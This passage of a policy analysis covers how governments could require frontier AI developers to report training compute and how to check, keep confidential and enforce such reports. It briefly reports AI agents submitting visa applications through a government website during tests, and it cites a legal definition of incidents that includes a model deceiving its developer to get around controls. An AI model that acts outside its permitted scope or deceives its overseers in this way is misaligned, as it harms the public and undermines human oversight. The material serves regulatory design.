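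The BIS draft is harder to classify. A developer would have told BIS that it planned a run above 10²⁶ operations, but the topics BIS listed for its follow-up questions did not include the run's actual total or the size of a cluster. The executive order had asked for each cluster's location and total computing power. BIS could still have requested both missing figures, because it was free to ask about other topics. A drafter who wants to know how much compute developers use should make the run's total a required field.

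### The federal requirement of October 2026 and the disclosure proposals

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had set up five days earlier, said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The immediate cause was Anthropic's admission that its AI agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The task force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mechanism for monitoring compliance and no sanctions. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the task force's statement sets no penalty for reporting late.

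The requirement's legal force is doubtful. No known statute or regulation backs it, and the task force still seemed to see a binding duty as a future step. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting when its head, Jay Clayton, spoke on 17 October. The task force has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. For now the requirement is a political demand, though developers that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply. It covers only incidents, not compute.

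Later in October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal has no legal force, and a developer could describe AI's part in the work without giving any compute figure. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

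### Who reports

The developer is the best choice to report compute use because it knows which computing jobs went into which model. A compute provider sees only how many chips a customer used, so its records are better suited to checking the developer's figures.

The drafter also has to decide which developers the duty covers. BIS's draft used a test of nationality and location, covering American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law together with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company would still have been covered if it trained abroad, but a Chinese company that trained a model in China and sold it to Americans would have had nothing to report. New York's law instead applies if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model wholly or partly in the state. That test covers foreign developers too, although a state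 office has little power to inspect a data centre in another country. A national authority could use both tests and accept some foreign figures without being able to check them.

BIS counted universities and research centres as companies. New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research. These exemptions make little difference to small projects, because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already excludes them. They could matter if a university took part in a very large training run, which an authority would want reported.

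New York's revenue test has a similar weakness as a way to learn about compute. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a basic report on it and report incidents, but only those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, have to register and file quarterly summaries. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for such a model cost about $70 million, so a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train one without registering. Revenue is a reasonable way to spare small companies from writing long safety frameworks, but a compute report is much shorter. Everyone above the compute threshold should have to file one, and a company test should only add developers to the list.

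BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that 10²⁶ operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" at the time had needed. The low number of companies made the duty easier to defend, because a US agency normally has to analyse how a new rule affects small businesses, and BIS could certify that this one would affect hardly any.

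### What triggers a report

Under the BIS draft, a company had to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The definition of training included reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is the usual convention. Otherwise, a developer could have counted this as one operation and halved its total.

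The cluster trigger covered machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting Development Of Advanced* (2024) notes that the executive order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second. The draft's higher threshold would have covered fewer clusters. The top speed had to exclude gains from "sparsity", a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and makes the rated speed look higher.

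With chips that do 10¹⁵ operations per second, a cluster reaches the limit at 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation they would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and complete a run of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The two triggers therefore fit together well, because a cluster just large enough to report could finish a reportable run in a month. But the draft didn't specify a numerical precision. The same chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the limit to 50,000 chips. A drafter should either name the precision or state the limit as a number of chips of a given type.

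A cluster trigger gives an authority earlier and firmer knowledge than a run trigger, because a building with 100,000 chips takes a long time to construct and is hard to hide, while a developer can change its training plans in an afternoon. But it would also require reports from the owners of many large clusters that never train a frontier model. It also misses a developer that spreads a run over several smaller sites with slower connections between them. The run trigger would still apply in that case, so the draft was right to include both.

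The executive order had a third threshold, of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS left these models to a separate survey. A lower threshold makes sense in a field where small models can be dangerous, but even this one would not have covered AlphaFold 2.

In California and New York, incidents also trigger a reporting duty. New York's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Incident reports may be more useful for safety than a compute figure, but they don't show the size of training runs, and they arrive after something has gone wrong.

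### What the report contains

BIS planned to collect information in two steps. A company would first send a short email to say that it was carrying out or planning a reportable activity. BIS would then send it questions about

- the training itself, and how the company protected it against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws;
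- anything else that affected the model's safety or national security.

The company had 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct them, then 7 days for each further round of clarification. Even if BIS always replied the same day, a company that used its full time for one correction and one clarification would take 51 days. The 29-day run on 100,000 chips would be over by then.

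Open questions let an authority ask about whatever is most worrying that year without rewriting the rule, but they make answers hard to compare, because two developers may receive different questions or read the same one differently. This would be a serious problem in a compute report, since the authority needs to add up the figures. A fixed form for the compute figures, with the right to ask open questions afterwards, keeps the figures comparable and lets the authority ask about new concerns.

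BIS forecast that the duty would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, or some 330 hours for each of 15 companies. This is little work for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. The estimate includes the questions on security and safety tests, which take longer to answer than questions about compute, but BIS didn't publish a breakdown.

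New York's statute requires large developers to give only names, addresses, their main owners and three contact people when they register. Privately held companies have to list everyone who owns 5% or more, while publicly traded ones list only owners of 50% or more. Developers renew the form every two years, or sooner if their details change. But DIGIT can require further information on the form, and the New York State Senate's text also allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could probably use these powers to add a compute figure to the form without a new statute, which would be the shortest route to compute reporting in the United States.

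### Before or after training

A report before training gives the authority time to act, for example by asking what safety tests the developer has planned. It is also the only kind that can warn of a model that the developer uses only internally. But its compute figure is only a forecast, because a run may fail, stop early or continue for longer than the developer expected. A report after training can use measured chip time and is much more accurate.

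BIS chose advance notice, on four fixed dates a year (15 January, April, July and October). Each notice had to cover the following six months, so a run planned well ahead would appear in two notices. But if a developer decided on 16 April to start a 35-day run the next day, training would finish in May and BIS would first hear of it in July. This should be rare, because frontier runs need scarce chips that developers reserve long in advance, but a drafter can prevent it by also requiring notice a fixed number of days before a run starts.

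Under the EU's rule, the two weeks begin when the model passes the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this in advance because they allocate compute before training. The rule ties the deadline to the training run, which avoids the wait for the next quarterly date. But it also depends on what the developer knew and when, which an authority may find hard to prove. For example, a developer that planned a run of 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP can honestly say that it didn't expect to pass the threshold.

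California and New York require model reports when a model is released. This timing suits customers who want to know what they are buying, but it is too late for an authority that wants early warning, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Both states partly fill this gap by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. In New York, these are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review.

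The best way to report compute is to give a short notice before the run and a final figure after it. The notice lets the authority know that a run is coming, and the authority should use the final figure for any total. By comparing the two, it could also learn how well developers forecast their own use, which it should know before selling or distributing allowances for a future period.

### Who may see the figures

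Developers' main objection to reporting is that compute figures are trade secrets. A rival who saw an advance notice would learn when a new model is coming and roughly how large it is. A rival who saw a precise final figure could compare it with public test scores to work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Both are worth money to competitors, and possibly to foreign governments. BIS itself described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

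The usual reply is to keep the filings confidential. Under the Defense Production Act, BIS could not have published what it received unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm national defense. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public-records law. DIGIT must restrict the summaries to authorized staff. It may share either kind of report with other government bodies, and the exemption still applies when it does. But the exemption names only these two kinds of report, so if DIGIT began to collect compute figures, developers would have to rely on that law's general protection for trade secrets. A drafter should name compute reports in the exemption from the start.

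Legal confidentiality doesn't prevent theft, and a database of every frontier developer's training plans would be an obvious target for spies. BIS intended to receive its first notices by email, whereas Infobae reports that New York uses a secure portal. The simplest protection is to collect less, for example by asking developers to estimate compute by the hardware method, which doesn't reveal the model's design.

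If reports were completely secret, nobody outside the authority could tell whether the regime was working. One compromise is to publish ranges. For example, the authority could publish only that a model took between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who knew the chips and the length of the run, but not the utilisation, could estimate the total about as precisely, so competitors would learn little from the published range. Allowances need exact totals, so the developer could file the exact figure and the authority could publish only the range.

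The other compromise is to publish totals for the whole industry. From 2028, DIGIT has to produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and an authority could treat compute the same way. Aggregation protects companies less when there are few of them. Suppose three developers use 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the authority publishes the total of 10²⁷. The largest developer can subtract its own use and learn that its two rivals used 5 × 10²⁶ between them. If it has a good estimate for one rival, it can then work out the other's use. A total for ten developers would reveal less about each, but a few of them will account for most of the compute, so those few could still estimate each other's use.

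Delay helps with both methods. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so the largest run from a year ago is about a quarter the size of the current largest. An authority could therefore publish annual counts of the runs in each range, with a year's delay. The trade-secret objection is strong against publishing plans, much weaker against filing them in confidence, and weaker still against publishing old figures in wide ranges.

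New York has a different rule for documents that developers publish themselves. Developers may black out trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This works for a long safety framework, but it would not work for a compute figure, because a developer could black out the only number it has to report.

### The penalty for silence

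The penalty for failing to report has to outweigh what a developer gains from secrecy. The BIS draft was weak on this point. Mayer Brown gives the maximum penalty as a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost $70 million, which is 7,000 times the fine, so only the threat of prison could have deterred anyone. BIS could also have compelled a company to answer.

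New York's fines are larger but still modest for the companies concerned. The fine for failing to register or to correct false information is $1,000 a day. A full year of either violation would come to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The statute also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration, which is probably the stronger threat. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file other documents or report incidents, and up to $3 million for later ones. These larger penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

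The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3%, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which no developer could treat as a business expense. A percentage also needs no revision as the industry grows. A fine that large would be disproportionate for a report filed a week late, so a sensible scale starts with a daily fine and keeps the percentage for deliberate concealment. Honest errors need different treatment. For example, BIS allowed 14 days to complete a deficient report, and New York doesn't punish a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

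A penalty also depends on someone noticing that a developer has failed to report. BIS had a good way to detect this. Once a company had reported, it had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. A missing confirmation would itself have been a violation, and BIS could have spotted it without knowing anything about the company's training runs. This doesn't help with a developer that has never reported, but California's whistleblower protections and records from compute providers might. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative if the developer fails to notify it.

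### A minimal report for about ten developers

With about ten developers, an authority can read every report closely and doesn't need a long form. The table shows a form that is sufficient for counting training compute, filled in for an imaginary run on 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The developer plans 60 days of training but needs 66.

| Field | Notice before training | Report after training |
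|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, affiliates, contact person | Any changes |
| Run | Code name, and any earlier model it builds on | Same code name |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 April | 1 March to 5 May |
| Chips | 100,000, with model and precision (16-bit) | 158 million chip-hours |
| Place | Data centre and compute provider | Any changes |
| Utilisation | 40%, expected | 40%, measured |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
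| Division of the total | Not needed | 1.8 × 10²⁶ pre-training, 0.5 × 10²⁶ reinforcement learning |
| Signature | A named executive | A named executive |

The authority can check the reported total by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, utilisation and time. It knows where to check because the form names the data centre and the compute provider. The code name links the two reports without revealing what the developer will call the product. The form leaves out the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which developers guard most closely. It also leaves out safety tests, because existing laws already cover them and the answers take much longer to write.

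Developers could send the notice 30 days before training starts and the final report 30 days after it ends, with a correction in between if the expected total changes by more than 30%. The final report should follow one published rule about which operations count.

Each developer would also file one annual figure for all the compute it used in development, including experiments and abandoned runs. A pure reporting regime wouldn't need this figure, but an authority that might later introduce allowances should collect it from the first year, because it can't set a sensible cap without knowing how much compute developers already use. If each of ten developers did one or two large runs a year, the authority would receive 20 to 40 run reports and ten annual figures, all of which a handful of technically trained staff could check.

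## Checking what developers report

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the three had an independent technical way to verify these figures. An authority can still compare a report with records that other parties keep. In the imaginary run from the reporting form, 100,000 chips trained for 66 days, and the developer reported 158 million chip-hours, 40% utilisation and a total of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip-hours are fairly easy to confirm, but the utilisation is much harder.

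### Compute providers' records

If the developer rented its chips, the provider's invoices should also show about 158 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most

158 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in that time. Billing data therefore give a firm upper limit, but they don't show how far below it the run stayed. If utilisation was really 31%, the total was about 1.8 × 10²⁶, or 5 × 10²⁵ less than the developer reported. An authority that wants exact totals should make developers keep utilisation logs and should assume a high figure, such as 60%, for any run without them.

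Providers also hold other useful data, such as power draw and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can use such non-confidential data to work out how much compute a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. The paper gives providers four roles: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records for the authority, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Record-keeping is the easiest to start because most of the records already exist.

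Identifying the type of job is less certain. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data from a computing centre at MIT. Suppose a general-purpose cloud runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, but also 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of the jobs it flags will be AI training. A flag would therefore justify questioning the customer but not fining them. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

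A provider's records also cover only its own machines. Google and Meta train mainly in their own data centres, so their provider records come from the same company that is reporting. By Epoch AI's median estimates, their labs had about two-fifths of the five American developers' compute at the end of 2025. Even a separate provider may not be fully independent, since some own shares in the developers they supply. The authority therefore needs evidence from outside both the developer and the provider.

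### Chip sales and electricity

The authority can use chip suppliers' sales records to check reports from developers that own their data centres. The records show how many chips a developer received, which limits how much compute it can have used, but they don't show what the chips were used for. If a developer reports a cluster of 60,000 chips and its supplier delivered 100,000, the authority can ask where the other 40,000 are. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as having resold them, rented them out or used them to serve customers.

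This check is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023, according to Ansari. Customs data already allow rough tracking of shipments between countries. A registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard would be more precise, but no authority runs one yet.

Electricity use offers a check on the size of a site, because the utility has its own meter. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, and the 66-day run uses about 220 gigawatt-hours. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A frontier run of this size needs nearly a thousand times as much power.

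A power meter doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, simulating the climate or pricing financial products. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead an authority to mistake other work for AI training. Power data are best used to find large undeclared sites, or to show that a declared site was busy when its owner reported it idle. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

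### Inspections

Inspectors can connect the chip-hours to a particular model. On site, they can count the chips, read the logs of which jobs ran when, and compare the measured utilisation with the report. They can also see whether the developer left out experiments and abandoned runs, which matters for an annual total. But inspectors can't watch a run that has already ended, so the check depends on logs that the developer has kept. The reporting duty should therefore require developers to keep job logs until the authority has had time to audit them.

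Inspections take a lot of staff time and can't provide continuous monitoring, but they are practical for an industry this small. If ten developers each trained at five sites, one visit to each site a year would mean about one inspection a week. The most demanding audits aren't yet feasible. Ansari describes them as including short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips to detect active deception. An authority that checks companies under its own laws can manage without such audits, because it can compel documents and testimony.

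### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table shows those that are most useful for checking a compute figure.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Provider usage and billing data; recognising training jobs when customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade data; physical inspection |
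| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks; a chip registry; software that confirms a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips; cryptographic proof that a logged run produced a given model |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Chips that start a large run only after several parties have approved it |

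A meter inside the chip would settle the dispute over utilisation, because it would count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules where providers cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chip companies had started in December 2026, secure meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

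Domestic regulation doesn't need to wait for them. Ansari argues that protection against commercial companies only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, and that even between governments the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. Together, the deployable mechanisms in the table can probably establish chip-hours reliably and utilisation roughly. That is enough for reporting, but under an allowance regime the authority would need inspections to reduce the remaining error.

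### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States imposed some of these duties on chip suppliers and foreign data centres, for a different purpose. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre gives such companies access to a large volume of computing power. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

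The limit is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, summed over all the chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit. Because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, it stays about the same at any precision, which avoids the ambiguity in the cluster threshold of BIS's 2024 draft.

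This limit is tiny for frontier training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. TPP also measures speed, so it shows how large a cluster a customer can use but not how many operations the customer performs.

The rule combines several duties:

- **Customer checks.** A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
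- **Periodic reports.** Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever rents them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An article in National Law Review (2026) lists the contents, which include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.
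- **Transition.** Data centres that already provided this much computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so they have until 17 February 2027.

BIS announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions. It does not provide for audits of any developer's training total, and it does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so it would not help an authority check the figures of an American developer that trains there.

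Its methods are still useful to a drafter. The presumption against a data centre whose operator won't answer means the authority doesn't have to prove what the operator is hiding, and a reporting regime could treat missing utilisation logs the same way. The monthly reports could also be the start of a chip registry, though it would cover only certain buyers in five countries.

The rule is too new to show whether such duties work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate computing services, because BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have granted that authority, and Congress never passed it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. ChinaTalk also worries about an exemption for systems that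 only recommend products or content. To apply the exemption, BIS has to know what the chips are doing, which sales and power records don't show.

### Runs divided among sites or companies

Suppose three subsidiaries of one company each contribute 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same model, using different providers. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to exceed New York's threshold, but each provider's records show only a third of it. Companies divide work this way for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or power at one site. Without a rule for adding the parts together, the authority would treat a frontier model as three smaller projects.

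The November rule has such a provision for sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12 million limit applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to operate as one, even if they are only digitally connected. Such provisions may become more important. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

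For companies, the drafter needs a test of common ownership. BIS used one in its 2025 Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to any foreign company that restricted parties own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains that the shares of several restricted owners count together, so a company is covered if two of them hold 30% and 25%. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, but the test would suit a compute rule too. It would need to be combined with a test of control, because an owner can control a company with a smaller stake. The November 2026 rule tests for both.

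Even a test of control would miss two independent companies that train a model together. A reporting rule should therefore require companies under common control to file one combined annual total, and everyone who contributes compute to the same model to file one combined report for that run. In an allowance regime, each partner would hand in allowances for its own share of the compute.

The authority has to add up usage across providers, because no provider can see a customer's use elsewhere. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 7 million chip-hours on the example chips at 40% utilisation. If every provider reported customers above that level, the authority would see all three subsidiaries.

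### What a penalty has to cost

Checks deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that misreporting gains a developer $50 million and the authority detects it one time in five. A fine F deters a developer that cares only about money if

0.2 × F > $50 million, so F > $250 million.

If a developer that gets caught must also give up the $50 million, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Better detection lowers the necessary fine, but it doesn't make a small fine sufficient.

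| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain | Developer's expected profit with a $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Above $250 million | $49.8 million |
| 50% | Above $100 million | $49.5 million |
| 80% | Above $62.5 million | $49.2 million |
| 100% | Above $50 million | $49 million |

A fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, therefore can't deter a developer from misreporting for this gain, even if the authority catches every false report. The gain may be much smaller under a scheme that only requires reporting, since a false report then mainly spares the developer paperwork and scrutiny. Under an allowance scheme, it could easily be this large. If an allowance for 10²⁴ FLOP cost $1 million, the gap between 31% and 40% utilisation in the example run would be worth about $50 million.

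Suspending a developer's access to compute is a stronger sanction. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day. If the developer had to keep paying rent while barred from training, a 52-day suspension would cost it about $250 million, before counting the delay to its products. Providers could carry out the suspension, as they already suspend customers for other reasons. For a developer with its own data centres, the authority would need the power to order the developer directly to stop training.

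Repeat penalties can also reach the required sum if the law counts each day or each false report as a separate violation. At $1 million a day, that would take 250 days. After finding a false report, the authority should be able to review earlier reports and penalise any that were also false, because otherwise the developer would pay only for the period in which it got caught.

Personal liability can deter false reports because the company receives the $50 million saving, while the executive who signed the report faces a fine, a ban from similar posts or prison. Few executives would take that risk for money that goes mostly to shareholders. The law should reserve personal penalties for statements that the signatory knew to be false, so that honest errors stay out of court.

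### The surveillance objection

When the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, civil-liberties and industry groups objected. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) pointed out that most of these companies also fall under the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects the privacy of customer records. ITIF, a technology-policy institute, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that hackers might target the identity documents the companies would have to collect. Ansari adds that an oppressive government could misuse tools such as chip registries, or that large AI companies could turn the rules against smaller rivals.

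These objections are strong against a regime that makes every provider identify and monitor every customer, but much weaker against one that checks about ten developers. At the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, 7 million chip-hours would cost a customer about $14 million, so a duty to report customers above that level would not affect private individuals or ordinary businesses. The authority would need the customer's name, ownership and chip-hours, but no access to its data, code or users' conversations. Even inspections would intrude on few people besides the developers' own staff, since they would cover only fifty sites.

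Whatever the number of sites, a government could use inspections to harass a company that had criticised it, or pass a developer's plans to a favoured rival. The law can limit this abuse by allowing the authority to use the records only for checking compute, setting a date for deleting them, and letting developers challenge an inspection in court. It should also authorise providers to hand over the specified records, so that they can meet the reporting duty without breaking privacy law.

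The reporting threshold also needs to stay high. If a domestic reporting duty used a limit as low as the 758 chips in the November rule, it would cover universities and many small companies, and the argument that relies on few developers having to report would no longer hold.

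## What reporting rules have achieved in their first years

A reporting rule can give a government new information, change what companies do, or help legislators write better rules later. There is little public evidence that AI reporting rules have done any of these, mainly because most filings are confidential. The exception is a European rule that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Outsiders have counted and graded these summaries.

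| Rule | Expected result | Known by December 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Continuous reports on large runs, clusters and safety tests | One survey in January 2024; no permanent rule | The answers, the number of respondents, any use of the answers |
| EU AI Act: notification | A notice for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Requests for information to about 30 companies, on other duties | The number of notices and the compute figures in them |
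| EU AI Act: training data | A public summary for every model | 39 summaries in August 2026, about 20 missing | The Commission's own assessment |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries | A filing portal; one major incident outside the duty | The number and content of filings |

### The American survey of 2024

The executive order told the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports, but the department completed only one round. In January 2024 the White House announced that companies had to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. Mayer Brown concluded that the announcement referred to that month's mandatory survey by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. By September, major AI developers and compute providers had sent in initial responses, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for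 Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act keeps those responses secret, so nobody outside the government can judge how much the government learned.

BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 contains no sign that the government knew more about training compute than a careful outsider did, though BIS may have been vague on purpose to protect the survey's respondents. BIS explained that it would use the information to decide whether to encourage certain kinds of model, which models were secure enough for military suppliers, and whether the country needed to invest in defences against misuse. It didn't name any decision that it had already based on the survey. Almost eight months after the survey went out, BIS still estimated that anywhere from zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It cited Epoch AI's public tracking of large models to support its statement that the training threshold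 exceeded virtually all models in use.

The survey may also have persuaded BIS to raise the executive order's network threshold for clusters, but BIS gave no reason for the change.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to keep collecting reports. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could send out another survey, but the old answers would be of little use as a baseline. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they are now more than fifty times as large as in January 2024.

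### The European Union's first months of enforcement

Developers have had to notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. There should be many notices. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. No such list or count of the notices is known to be public, so outsiders can't calculate how many developers comply.

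The Commission's most visible use of its new powers has been to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the regulator and 29 August was a Saturday.

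Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures fit better with Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in total.

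The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. The Commission may have learned a good deal about safety practices from the replies, but it has not published them. Arab48 notes that a request for information does not establish a violation.

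Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. No fine, restriction or recall under these powers is known to have followed.

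Earlier in 2026, the notification duty did little to help European officials understand a model that worried them. Claude Mythos Preview had started a public debate about AI and cybersecurity, and Anthropic had restricted access to selected companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, although the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unasked. An authority can learn from a notice with a compute figure that a powerful model exists, but it has to test the model to find out what the model can do.

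Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, as Mätzler reports. These channels could reveal a model that its developer never notified the Commission about, but there are no published results from them yet.

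### Training-data summaries, before and after enforcement

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model. This requirement covers many of the same companies as the compute-reporting rules and took effect on the same dates, so it is the best available evidence on how developers respond to a disclosure rule, even though it doesn't concern compute.

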